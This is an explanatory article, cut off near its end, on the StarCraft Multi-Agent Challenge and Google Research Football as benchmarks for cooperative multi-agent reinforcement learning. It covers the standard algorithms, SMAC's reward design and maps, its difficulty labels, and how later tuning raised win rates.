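# The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and Google Research Football: what they test and how they differ

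## The problem of training a team that must act on separate observations

Researchers use two game environments from 2019, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) and Google Research Football (GRF), to test cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains several learning programs, called agents, on one shared reward. In SMAC, each agent commands one unit in a short battle in the strategy game StarCraft II and sees only what lies near that unit. In GRF, an agent controls a footballer in a simulated drill or a whole match and by default sees the entire pitch.

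In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and observes again. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Training changes the policy to increase the total of future rewards, usually counting later rewards a little less.

There are two main ways to do this. A value-based method estimates Q(s, u), the total reward expected after taking action u in situation s, and picks the action with the highest estimate. The best-known one, Q-learning, moves its estimate after each step towards r + γ max Q(s′, u′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Most such methods use a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected result. The critic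 is needed only during training, so it can use information that the agent doesn't have when it acts.

### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model of a team in this position is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple ⟨S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, γ⟩:

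- S is the set of states. One state s holds everything that is true of the game at a given moment.
- n is the number of agents.
- U is the set of actions open to each agent. One choice per agent makes up a joint action **u**.
- P(s′ | s, **u**) is the probability that the game moves from s to s′ when the team plays **u**.
- r(s, **u**) is the reward. There is only one, and the whole team shares it.
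- Z is the set of possible observations, and O(s, i) is what agent i observes in state s.
- γ is the discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that shrinks later rewards.

Agent i chooses its action uᵢ using a policy πᵢ(uᵢ | τᵢ), where τᵢ is the history of its own observations and actions. This history does not include the other agents' observations.

A small example shows how separate observations can lower a team's reward. Two agents face an enemy that is to the north or to the south, with equal probability. Agent 1 is far enough forward to see where the enemy is, but agent 2 is further back and sees no enemy. The team earns 1 if both agents move toward the enemy and 0 otherwise. The two starting states, s_N and s_S, satisfy O(s_N, 1) ≠ O(s_S, 1) but O(s_N, 2) = O(s_S, 2). A single controller with access to both observations would earn 1 every time, but the separate agents can average at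 most 1/2, because agent 2 has the same history in both states and must behave the same way in both.

If the agents have a second step and agent 2 can see what its teammate just did (SMAC shows an agent the last actions of nearby allies), agent 2 can stand still, watch agent 1 walk north, and then follow. The team gets its reward one step late. The policy depends on a history and not just on the current view because an agent may have to use earlier observations to work out something it cannot see now.

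The general problem is very hard to solve optimally in the worst case. According to Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a Dec-POMDP with a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete, which means essentially doubly exponential effort, while the effort for a fully observable problem grows polynomially with its size. If every agent sees the full state, most of the added difficulty disappears because the problem can be solved centrally and each agent given its part of the solution. This matters for GRF because its default view hides little.

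### Three difficulties

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. On one SMAC map, five marines, the basic infantry unit, fight six. Under the action list in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid et al., 2019), each marine has 12 actions: four moves, an attack on each of the six enemies, stop, and a "no-op" for dead units. A controller that chose for all five at once would face 12⁵ = 248,832 joint actions at every step. (Living marines cannot use the no-op, so the maximum with all five alive is 11⁵ = 161,051.) On the map with 27 marines against 30, the same count gives 36 actions each and about 10⁴² joint actions. Five agents that choose separately compare only 5 × 12 = 60 options in total, which is a practical reason to split the decision even when the task doesn't require it.

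When agents share a reward, they also can't tell which of them earned it. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, illustrate this with a two-player football team that trains on goals scored. One player becomes the better shot. The other gets worse results on average when it shoots, so it learns to stop shooting and never improves. They call this the "lazy agent" problem, and they saw it happen when one central learner controlled both agents. Agents that learn separately have a different problem. They receive rewards for things a teammate did out of their sight, and they credit whatever they were doing at the time.

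The last difficulty is that every agent is part of every other agent's environment. As a teammate's policy changes during training, an action that worked earlier may stop working, even though the rules of the game stay the same. This is called nonstationarity. Sunehag and colleagues cite an older result that independent Q-learners cannot distinguish a teammate's exploration from randomness in the game, and fail even on a one-shot problem with two agents and three actions each.

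### Training together, acting apart

Training normally happens in a simulator, which holds the full state. Most methods exploit this through centralised training with decentralised execution. The learning algorithm may use every agent's history and the global state, but each finished policy may use only its own agent's history. SMAC makes this a rule by allowing agents to exchange observations, network weights and gradients during training but not during testing.

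Amato calls this by far the most popular approach and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it. He counts any method as centralised training if it uses something during learning that is unavailable during execution. This includes parameter sharing, a very common shortcut in which all agents train one network and each receives an identity number as an extra input so that they can still behave differently.

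The benefit of the extra information is less clear. In policy-gradient methods, the team's gradient splits exactly into one gradient per agent, as long as all agents learn at the same time from the same games. Amato concludes that, under mild assumptions, a central critic has no theoretical advantage over separate ones, and that in practice the two often perform similarly, though the central critic is sometimes worse.

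### The algorithms that recur

**Independent Q-learning** (IQL) runs ordinary Q-learning in each agent and treats the teammates as part of the environment. It has no convergence guarantee, because the teammates change their behavior as they learn. Even correct values may not be enough for the agents to coordinate. Suppose two agents score only if they choose the same one of two actions. Each agent may correctly value both actions equally, and then they can't use those values to settle on the same one. IQL still performs better than these problems might suggest, and it remains a standard baseline.

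**VDN**, the value-decomposition network of Sunehag and colleagues, trains the agents' values jointly by assuming that they add up:

Q_tot = Q₁(τ₁, u₁) + … + Qₙ(τₙ, uₙ)

Training uses the team reward to adjust the sum, and the learning signal flows back through the sum into each agent's own network. After training, each agent chooses the action that maximises its own term. Because the terms are separate, these choices form the same joint action that a central controller would pick by maximising the sum.

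**QMIX**, the method of Rashid and colleagues, keeps that last property and drops the sum. A mixing network combines the agents' values in any way that satisfies

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

The team's value must not fall when an agent's own value rises. This guarantees that the agents' individual best choices together form the best joint choice. The mixing network meets this condition by keeping its weights non-negative. Other networks generate those weights from the global state, so the state can influence the mix freely. During execution, the agents use only their own networks.

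A two-step game from the same paper shows the effect of the change. Agent 1 first chooses between two rooms. In the safe room, the team gets 7 whatever it does. In the other room, it gets 8 if both agents play B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. No sum of one value per agent can fit the second room's payoffs, because 0 + 8 would have to equal 1 + 1. When all four outcomes are sampled equally, the closest sum estimates the payoff of 8 as 6.5. VDN learned a value of 6.51, so its agents chose the safe room and got 7, while QMIX learned the correct value and its agents got 8.

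QMIX is also limited, because it cannot represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. If the 0 in the second room is changed to a 2, matching on A beats a mismatch, and QMIX can no longer fit the table exactly. QMIX still finds the best joint action in that case, so it can learn the right policy even when its table is wrong.

**COMA** comes from the policy-gradient side and goes straight at the credit problem. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced it with one central critic and a separate baseline for each agent:

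Aᵢ = Q(s, **u**) − Σ πᵢ(u′ | τᵢ) Q(s, (u′, **u**₋ᵢ)), summed over agent i's possible actions u′

The second term is the average value over every action agent i could have taken, with the teammates' actions **u**₋ᵢ held fixed. Subtracting it leaves the difference that agent i's own choice made.

**IPPO** and **MAPPO** are team versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far a single update can move the policy. PPO takes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow band around 1. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two methods by what the critic receives. In IPPO (independent PPO) the critic receives the agent's local observation, and in MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) it also receives global information.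 On the football drills the two methods were equivalent because each agent's observation already described the full state, so the paper reports a single set of results under the name MAPPO.

A critic that receives only the state gives a position the same value whether or not agent 2 has found out where the enemy is, although the team's prospects differ between the two cases. Amato calls such critics unsound for Dec-POMDPs in general, but adds that they can work well where agents see nearly everything. He gives SMAC as an example, even though partial observability is one of the benchmark's selling points. On SMAC, Yu and colleagues used a critic that received the state combined with features specific to each agent.

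The **Multi-Agent Transformer** (MAT) abandons separate execution. One part of its network takes in all the agents' observations together, and another picks the actions one agent at a time, taking into account the choices already made. This reduces the five marines' options from 248,832 back to 60, without any assumption about how their values combine. However, during play every agent needs its teammates' observations and the choices of those ahead of it in the order. Papers often classify MAT as centralised training with decentralised execution, which Amato points out is wrong, although a variant called MAT-Dec does act separately. In the north-south example, MAT could earn the full 1 on the first step where QMIX could average only 1/2, so a higher score for MAT is not by itself evidence of a better learning method.

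### Why two benchmarks appeared in 2019

By 2019 several of these methods existed, but it was hard to tell which was better. VDN's inventors had tested it on two-player mazes they designed themselves, while COMA's had used a set of StarCraft battles. Samvelyan and colleagues complained that most papers in the field used one-off toy problems, sometimes tuned to the algorithm being proposed, which made real progress hard to measure. They wanted a shared test for teams, like the Atari games used in single-agent research. They chose cooperative tasks partly because these are easier to score than games with mixed motives, where the result depends on which opponents the evaluator picks.

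SMAC's design follows from that aim. DeepMind's AlphaStar had recently played the full game of StarCraft II impressively, but with one central controller for the whole army. Samvelyan and colleagues used the game engine but gave each unit its own agent with a restricted view, so that all three difficulties above would be present. They were not trying to produce a better StarCraft player. They also released PyMARL, a code library with several of the competing algorithms, so that others could run the comparison.

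GRF was built to address different problems. In *Google Research Football*, Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019) wanted a good general environment for reinforcement learning and found the existing ones too easy, too computationally demanding, too predictable, or tied to restrictive licences. They cite StarCraft II as an example of both heavy computation and closed software. The lack of multiplayer environments was only one of several problems they listed.

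The main Google Research Football experiments used three single-agent algorithms: PPO, IMPALA (a policy-gradient method that spreads its work over many machines) and Ape-X DQN (a large-scale form of Q-learning). Each controlled one active player at a time while a scripted program moved the rest of the team. Only one small experiment tested cooperation between learned players, with the policy controlling one, two or three attackers in a short drill. Researchers can switch off the scripted teammates, and Kurach and colleagues suggested this for future work on cooperation.

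SMAC set rules for what information an agent could use when it acted, and GRF mostly did not. Researchers who used GRF to study teamwork therefore had to decide how many players to train, what each player would observe, and whether one policy or several would control them.

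## SMAC: how a battle works and which skills win it

SMAC tests only what StarCraft players call micromanagement, the moment-to-moment control of individual units. Its agents don't run an economy or construct buildings. Human players also practise micromanagement separately from the full game.

### One episode

On the 5m_vs_6m map, five marines fight six, and every episode begins with the same units in the same places at full health. The opponent is a scripted program that comes with StarCraft II and does not learn. It controls all six enemies together and orders them to attack at the start.

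At every step, an agent receives a list of numbers describing what is within its sight range, a circle of radius 9 around its unit. For each living unit inside the circle, friend or enemy, the list contains its distance, relative position along two axes, health, shield and unit type. Only units of the Protoss, one of the game's three factions, have shields, which attackers must remove before they can hurt the unit itself. Shields grow back if attackers leave the unit alone.

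Each agent observes a fairly short list of numbers. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 numbers per agent for a map with three marines on each side. Four of these describe the agent's possible moves, five describe each of the other five units, and one is the agent's own health. For a map with ten units of mixed types on each side, the list has 160 numbers.

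An agent can't tell a dead teammate from a distant one, because neither appears in its observation. A marine that sees none of its four teammates can't know whether it is the last one left. SMACv2 later tested how much this limited view matters in practice. The environment can also show an agent the last actions of teammates in view and the height and walkability of the ground at eight points around it, but Samvelyan and colleagues left both out of their experiments.

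The agent then moves, attacks a particular enemy or stops. It can attack only enemies within its shooting range, which is 6. Its sight range is longer, so it normally sees an enemy before it can attack and has to walk closer first. In ordinary StarCraft, a player can order a unit to attack a distant target and the game will walk the unit there. Because of the range limit, SMAC's agents have to do most of that walking themselves.

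Each enemy adds an attack action, so the number of actions ranges from 7 against one enemy to 70 against 64. Medivacs, which are healing aircraft, have actions for healing each teammate instead of attack actions.

Many of these actions are illegal at any given moment, so the environment gives each agent a mask that marks the legal ones. If the nearest enemy is at distance 8, the mask rules out every attack. For a dead unit, it leaves only the no-op. The sample program in the benchmark's code repository, WhiRL's *SMAC*, shows the full cycle. It gets the observations and each agent's legal actions, picks a legal action at random for each agent, and submits all the choices together. The environment then returns a single reward for the team and reports whether the episode is over.

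An idle unit in the ordinary game shoots back when an enemy attacks it. Samvelyan and colleagues switched this off for the allied team because they wanted the agents to discover tactics for themselves. They copied the standard units and changed two settings so that the copies neither look for targets nor respond to attacks. An allied marine under fire therefore doesn't shoot back if its agent chooses "stop". The enemy units keep their normal behavior.

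The episode ends when one army is dead or when the map's time limit runs out. A timeout counts as a defeat, so a team gains nothing by running away for the whole episode. The main score is the win rate, the share of test episodes in which the team kills every enemy in time. During tests, the agents always take the action they rate best, without random exploration.

### The reward, and how a losing team can earn half of it

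SMAC offers a sparse reward, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between. An untrained team that loses every game would get the same −1 each time, with no sign of which losses were close. The default is a shaped reward, which also pays for progress during the battle. At each step, before scaling, it is

health lost by enemies + 10 × enemies killed + 200 if the team has just won.

The environment then scales the reward so that a team can earn at most about 20 per episode. The formula has no term for the team's own losses, so a team that wins with one marine left earns as much as a team that wins with all five.

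A marine has 45 hit points, so the maximum on 5m_vs_6m before scaling is:

- damage: 6 × 45 = 270
- kills: 6 × 10 = 60
- the win: 200

The maximum reward is 530 points before scaling. A team that kills five of the six enemies, never damages the sixth, and loses still earns 5 × 45 points for damage and 5 × 10 for kills. The total of 275 scales to 275/530 × 20 ≈ 10.4. A team that does this in every episode gets more than half the maximum reward with a win rate of zero.

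Another team might spread its fire and reduce all six enemies to 1 hit point each before it dies. It would earn 264 points, or about 10.0 after scaling. The two teams receive nearly the same reward, although the first was one kill away from winning and the second had killed no one.

The win bonus is always 200 points, so its share of the maximum reward shrinks as the enemy army grows. On 5m_vs_6m it is 38%. On the corridor map, the enemies are 24 zerglings (small, fast melee creatures) with 35 hit points each, so the maximum is 840 + 240 + 200 = 1,280 points and the win bonus is only 16% of it. A team that kills 20 zerglings and then loses earns a reward of about 14 out of 20. Average reward can therefore be high on a map the agents never win, and the same reward can reflect different results on different maps.

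Researchers can change the reward through settings in the code, but Samvelyan and colleagues strongly discourage tuning a different reward for each map.

### Three families of scenario

Map names mostly abbreviate the armies, so 3s_vs_5z means three stalkers against five zealots. Stalkers and hydralisks shoot from a distance, while zealots and zerglings have to get close. Banelings run at a target and explode, hurting everything nearby. Colossi are tall walking machines that can climb cliffs, and marauders are heavier infantry than marines. A spine crawler is a defensive structure that attacks enemies within reach.

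Samvelyan and colleagues sort the maps into three families. The two armies are identical in symmetric scenarios, the enemy has extra units in asymmetric ones, and each micro-trick scenario calls for a particular maneuver. The last column below shows the win rate of a scripted team that always attacks the nearest enemy.

| Map | Allied team | Enemy team | Family | Scripted team's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
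| 2s3z | 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | the same | symmetric | 90% |
| 3s5z | 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | the same | symmetric | 42% |
| 1c3s5z | 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | the same | symmetric | 81% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 marines | 6 marines | asymmetric | 0% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 marines | 11 marines | asymmetric | 12% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 marines | 30 marines | asymmetric | 0% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | 3 stalkers, 6 zealots | asymmetric | 0% |
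| MMM2 | 1 medivac, 2 marauders, 7 marines | 1 medivac, 3 marauders, 8 marines | asymmetric | 0% |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 stalkers | 1 spine crawler | micro-trick: alternating fire | 0% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 stalkers | 5 zealots | micro-trick: kiting | 0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 hydralisks | 8 zealots | micro-trick: focus fire | 0% |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 zerglings, 4 banelings | the same | micro-trick: positioning | 43% |
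| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 colossi | 64 zerglings | micro-trick: positioning | 0% |
| corridor | 6 zealots | 24 zerglings | micro-trick: walling off | 0% |

**Focus fire** is the basic skill in nearly all of them. A marine with 1 hit point left does as much damage as a healthy one, so a team should concentrate on one enemy until it dies and then move to the next. The hard part is avoiding overkill, which means firing more shots at a target than it takes to kill it. A marine's shot does 6 damage, so five marines firing at the same enemy take off 30 of its 45 hit points, and three more shots will kill it. In the second volley, three marines should finish it and the other two should attack another enemy. The agents choose at the same moment and can't discuss it. A shared rule such as "attack the weakest enemy in range" would send all five to the same target again, so they need some way to divide the targets,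 such as by using their different positions.

Position also determines how many units can shoot. On 8m, a map from SMAC's first release with eight marines on each side, the trained QMIX agents formed a line before the fight so that they could all fire at once. Badly hurt marines then ran back out of the line. The asymmetric marine maps, where the enemy has more marines, leave less room for error. In early experiments on 10m_vs_11m, some QMIX agents were still getting into position when the enemy arrived. The extra marine matters more on 5m_vs_6m, where it gives the enemy a 20% advantage in numbers, than on 10m_vs_11m, where the advantage is 10%.

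**Protecting vulnerable units** matters when a team has several unit types. Some units do extra damage to certain kinds of armour, and the agents must learn from experience which enemies threaten which allies. On 2s3z, the enemy zealots do severe damage if they reach the allied stalkers. Successful QMIX teams sent their own zealots to intercept them. The zealots must move deliberately to do this, and other agents' units benefit first. On a map where each side has a medivac, a healing unit, QMIX teams learned to keep theirs out of danger, while teams trained with IQL or COMA did not.

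The key skill in 3s_vs_5z is **kiting**. Stalkers can shoot zealots from beyond the zealots' reach, so they fire, back away while the zealots chase them, and fire again. The three stalkers have to keep this up for most of a long episode. Samvelyan and colleagues suggested that the length itself makes the map hard, because the agents have more trouble working out which earlier steps led to the win.

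A related trick wins 2s_vs_1sc. The spine crawler attacks one stalker at a time, and the pair survives by making it switch targets whenever one of them has taken heavy damage. Samvelyan and colleagues compared QMIX agents that have a memory of earlier steps with QMIX agents that react only to the current observation. The median win rate on this map was 100% with memory and 10% without. Memory may help because an agent's observation leaves out its weapon's cooldown, the wait before it can fire again. On another map, where seven zealots must spread out so that 32 banelings can't blow them up together, both kinds of agent reached 100%.

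Winning most of the remaining maps depends on terrain and order of attack. On 2c_vs_64zg, the colossi use a cliff to delay the swarm and kill as many zerglings as possible before the rest surround them. On bane_vs_bane, winning teams send in their banelings first to do heavy damage, then attack with the zerglings.

On corridor, the six zealots should walk to a narrow gap and block it so that the 24 zerglings can't surround them. The shaped reward discourages this at first, because walking to the gap earns nothing, while hitting the nearest zergling earns points immediately. In the early experiments, all three algorithms learned to have the zealots attack from where they stood. Samvelyan and colleagues attributed this to poor exploration, since none of the algorithms had a method for seeking out unfamiliar situations.

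### What a one-rule script can win

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested how well focus fire works on its own by running a scripted heuristic for 1,000 episodes on each map. The script has the entire team attack the closest enemy until it dies, and then the next closest. It ignores the sight limit, so it has more information than the learning agents.

The script won 90% of its battles on 2s3z and 81% on 1c3s5z. IQL won 75% and 21% on these maps, and COMA won 43% and 31%. A high score on 2s3z is therefore weak evidence of teamwork, since a team can win 90% of its battles there by following one fixed rule.

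The same script never won on nine of the fourteen maps, and its win rate averaged 19% across all fourteen. Simple focus fire is clearly not enough for those nine, which include most of the benchmark's Hard and Super Hard maps.

A win rate of zero for the script doesn't always mean that a map is hard to learn. On 2s_vs_1sc there is only one enemy, so both stalkers attack the same target whatever they do. The script loses every time because neither stalker ever backs off. IQL won 100% of its test battles there and COMA 98%, which suggests that backing off is easy to learn by trial and error. The script's zero on 5m_vs_6m is a better sign of difficulty. The script concentrates its fire perfectly but still loses to a team with one extra marine, because it spends more shots than it needs to kill each target and never adjusts its position. IQL won 49% there and COMA 1%.

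### Skills that SMAC leaves out

The goal on all fourteen maps is to kill every enemy unit. *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) points out that this setup leaves out much of what makes StarCraft difficult. The armies start close together, so the agents hardly need to explore or plan a route, and they never have to choose between objectives. The win rate also doesn't show how a team won, since a team that wins by kiting gets the same score as one that wins by focus fire. In the Two-Bridge maps, a team can win either by reaching a beacon or by destroying the enemy, and the results show which it did.

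*HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, September 2025) is a benchmark of 12 StarCraft II scenarios, each built on one of the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of proverbs about cunning in war. The maps measure at least 80 × 80 grid squares, compared with the standard 32 × 32 in SMAC. Units have more of their abilities from the full game, such as burrowing underground or creating illusory copies. A team can often win by destroying a key building or, in one scenario, by surviving until time runs out.

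One scenario follows the stratagem "Besiege Wei to Rescue Zhao", named after a war of 354 BC in which a rescuing army attacked the besiegers' capital instead of the besiegers. Eight hellions, which are fast vehicles, and six marines are attacking the team's base. The team's seven zealots are too far away to save it and would probably lose a direct fight. But if they approach the enemy's command center, a trigger in the map sends the whole enemy force home to defend it. The hellions get back before the marines, so the zealots can fight the two groups one after the other.

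Hong and colleagues trained 21 algorithms on each scenario for 2 million steps, mostly with default settings. The table shows how many algorithms won any test games and the best win rate among them.

| Stratagem | Intended solution | Algorithms with any wins (of 21) | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill with a Borrowed Sword | Take control of the enemy's strongest unit | 19 | 100% |
| Shut the Door to Catch the Thief | Lower a wall to let enemies in, then raise it to trap them | 11 | 84% |
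| Create Something from Nothing | Scare the enemy off with illusory units | 8 | 100% |
| Clamour in the East, Attack in the West | Feint at one base and attack the other | 7 | 89% |
| Besiege Wei to Rescue Zhao | Threaten the enemy's base so that its army turns back | 3 | 100% |
| Secretly March to Chencang | Burrow or detour past the attackers and hit their base | 3 | 93% |
| Lure Your Enemy onto the Roof, Then Take Away the Ladder | Airlift units to high ground and block the ramp | 2 | 19% |
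| Shed Your Skin Like the Golden Cicada | Burrow and slip out of an encirclement | 1 | 3% |
| Lure the Tiger Down the Mountain | Draw the defenders out, then attack their base | 0 | 0% |
| Exchange the Role of Guest for That of Host | Fly troops into the enemy base and summon more there | 0 | 0% |
| Replace the Beams with Rotten Timbers | Let the enemy destroy a decoy building that releases reinforcements | 0 | 0% |
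| To Catch Something, First Let It Go | Sacrifice a few units so that the enemy leaves its defensive position | 0 | 0% |

Across 21 algorithms and 12 scenarios, nearly 80% of the 252 pairings had a win rate of zero. dTAPE, a policy-gradient method, did best overall and won games in six scenarios. QMIX won 88% of games in the borrowed sword scenario and 85% in the illusory units scenario, but only 1% in one other and none in the remaining nine. The 21 algorithms did not include IPPO or MAPPO.

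The zero win rates may come partly from the reward. Hong and colleagues changed SMAC's default so that a team also loses points, at half weight, for damage and deaths on its own side. In three of the four scenarios that no algorithm won, the intended solution begins with a sacrifice. The enemy in "Lure the Tiger Down the Mountain" leaves its base only after an allied unit dies, and the tanks in "To Catch Something, First Let It Go" leave their defensive mode only after killing at least three zerglings. An agent exploring at random would lose points for these sacrifices long before it learned that they help it win. Longer training or tuned settings might also raise the win rates, and the experiments don't separate these explanations.

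High scores in HLSMAC also need careful interpretation, because a team can win without using the stratagem. The RIIT algorithm won 93% of its games in "Secretly March to Chencang", but replays showed that it didn't follow the intended plan. In the scenario with the wall, human experts lower and raise the barriers once each, while the trained agents usually did so hundreds of times with no clear purpose. Hong and colleagues therefore added other measures, including how often a team uses its special abilities, how close it gets to key targets and how much damage it does to them.

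They also tested language-model agents based on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022. A main agent coordinated several others, each responsible for a group of units or a task such as controlling the wall. The instructions were mostly the stratagem's name or a brief explanation. For the encirclement scenario, the whole objective was "Use Slough Off the Cicada's Shell to escape." The agents showed a limited understanding of the strategies but failed all 12 scenarios. Because the model is old and the instructions were so short, the result is weak evidence about what current language models could do.

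## SMAC's difficulty labels and how the maps came to be solved

Each of SMAC's fourteen maps is labelled Easy, Hard or Super Hard. Samvelyan and colleagues chose the labels after running their experiments, based on how well a few algorithms of 2019 had done with one set of training settings. Within two years, other researchers had changed the settings and won at least 90% of test battles on every map.

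### Labels based on the scores of 2019

Samvelyan and colleagues trained each algorithm five times on each map. Every 10,000 steps they paused training, ran 32 test battles, and took the median win rate of the five runs. The table gives the highest median from the last 250,000 steps of training. Because this is the best of about 25 tests, it slightly overstates a team's average win rate.

| Map | Label | IQL | COMA | VDN | QMIX |
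|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | Easy | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 2s3z | Easy | 75% | 43% | 97% | 99% |
| 3s5z | Easy | 10% | 1% | 84% | 97% |
| 1c3s5z | Easy | 21% | 31% | 91% | 97% |
| 10m_vs_11m | Easy | 34% | 7% | 97% | 97% |
| 3s_vs_5z | Hard | 45% | 0% | 91% | 87% |
| bane_vs_bane | Hard | 99% | 64% | 94% | 85% |
| 5m_vs_6m | Hard | 49% | 1% | 70% | 70% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | Hard | 7% | 0% | 21% | 58% |
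| MMM2 | Super Hard | 0% | 0% | 1% | 69% |
| 27m_vs_30m | Super Hard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| 6h_vs_8z | Super Hard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | Super Hard | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| corridor | Super Hard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

QMIX won more than 95% of its battles on each of the five Easy maps. Samvelyan and colleagues kept these maps as a sanity check for new algorithms. Only QMIX made real progress on the Super Hard maps, and only on two of the five.

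The labels don't follow QMIX's scores exactly. QMIX did better on MMM2, which is labelled Super Hard, than on 2c_vs_64zg, which is labelled Hard. But none of the other algorithms won more than 1% of games on MMM2, while VDN won 21% on 2c_vs_64zg.

IQL, which has no mechanism for coordinating its agents, won 99% of its games on bane_vs_bane, a Hard map. The other three algorithms did worse, and their results varied a lot between runs. Samvelyan and colleagues did not explain this. The other methods may have done worse because they have to learn something about the whole team of 24 units, while IQL does not. IQL also won only 10% on 3s5z, an Easy map, so the two labels are reversed for someone working on independent learners.

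The Hard maps are also hard for different reasons. 2c_vs_64zg has only two agents, but each chooses among up to 70 actions. On 3s_vs_5z the reward is delayed, because the kiting lasts at least 100 steps. 5m_vs_6m needs precise control, and both VDN and QMIX stopped improving at about 70%. Samvelyan and colleagues blamed poor exploration for the failures on corridor and suspected that it was a problem on many of the Super Hard maps. A better exploration method might therefore help a lot on corridor and very little on 5m_vs_6m.

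Later authors have not always kept the original labels. *QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 3s5z and 10m_vs_11m as hard, although both were Easy in 2019.

### Independent agents win on Super Hard maps

The first big improvement came from IPPO, which uses less central information than QMIX. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained IPPO for 10 million steps. It won 80% of test battles on corridor, 60% on 6h_vs_8z and 90% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. QMIX had won 3% or less on each of these maps in 2019.

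IPPO's agents share network weights but make no other use of centralised training. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave the critics the full state instead of local observations, results on several hard maps were much worse. This was surprising, because most of the field was working on ways to use the full state during training.

They then removed parts of the algorithm to see which mattered. PPO limits changes to the policy, which is called clipping, and their version also clipped changes to the critic. With neither kind of clipping, the agents did poorly on all six maps tested. Clipping the policy was essential, while clipping the critic helped only on some maps, including corridor and MMM2.

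Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggested that clipping helps with nonstationarity, because agents have a more stable environment to learn in when their teammates' policies can't change much at once. To test whether clipping just slows learning down, they lowered the learning rate of the unclipped version, but it still did not match the clipped version. This counts against the simpler explanation but doesn't directly show that nonstationarity was the problem.

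They describe their tuning as mild, but their settings differ from map to map, including the network size, the amount of data in each update and the number of times the algorithm reuses that data.

Yu and colleagues followed with a larger study of IPPO and MAPPO, training each for up to 10 million steps. Their best version of MAPPO won between 84% and 100% of its games on each of the five Super Hard maps. IPPO was close behind on four of them but won only 70% on 27m_vs_30m. With the same number of training steps, both methods did at least as well as QMIX on most maps.

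In 2019, Samvelyan and colleagues took COMA's very poor results as evidence that value-based methods need fewer games to learn than policy-gradient methods do. That difference mostly disappeared with IPPO and MAPPO, which are policy-gradient methods.

Yu and colleagues didn't change the basic PPO algorithm for SMAC. They traced its performance to five choices:

- **Scaling the critic's targets.** The total reward that the critic has to predict changes a lot during training. They rescaled it using a running average and standard deviation, which often helped and never hurt.
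- **The critic's input.** Joining all the agents' observations together worked badly on maps with many agents. SMAC's own global state was better, but it leaves out details such as which actions an agent can take. Adding the agent's own observation to the global state worked best.
- **Reusing data.** PPO collects a batch of games and can train on it several times. Five or ten passes worked well, but 15 led to poor results on MMM2 and corridor. Splitting the batch into four parts was worse still, and MAPPO then solved none of the maps they selected for this test.
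- **Tighter clipping.** A common limit on the probability ratio for single agents is 0.2. On SMAC, limits of 0.2 or more often gave worse final policies. A limit of 0.05 slowed learning on some maps but was more reliable.
- **Enough games per update.** Below a certain batch size the final win rate was poor. Above it, more data per update brought little benefit and sometimes slowed learning.

Two of these choices, fewer passes and tighter clipping, limit how much the policies change at once. Like Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, Yu and colleagues proposed that this helps because agents learn better when their teammates change gradually.

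### The same QMIX with different settings

*Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) showed that QMIX could also win on the Super Hard maps. The researchers kept QMIX's mixing network and changed how they trained it. They ran eight copies of the game in parallel to collect 10 million steps in 9 hours on one processor and one graphics card. After they tuned QMIX for each map, its win rate rose from 0% to 100% on corridor, from 0% to 93% on 6h_vs_8z, and from 3% to 93% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

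Changing the optimiser, the rule that converts training errors into adjustments to the network's weights, had the largest effect. QMIX normally uses RMSProp. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with Adam, another standard optimiser, the win rate on corridor rose by 100 percentage points. They think Adam makes better use of the large amount of data that parallel games produce.

Exploration also mattered. QMIX's agents start by acting at random and do so less often as training continues. Extending this decline from 100,000 steps to 500,000 raised the win rate by 38 points on 6h_vs_8z and by 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but extending it to a million made training collapse. In 2019, Samvelyan and colleagues had reduced random actions to their minimum within 50,000 steps. Their suspicion about exploration looks right for 6h_vs_8z but less complete for corridor, where changing the optimiser made a large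 difference.

Three other changes helped:

- A wider network, with 256 units per layer instead of 64, added 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.
- A learning target that takes in rewards from several future steps sped up training, because the network's own estimate of the next step's value is unreliable early on. Giving the later rewards too much weight made training unstable.
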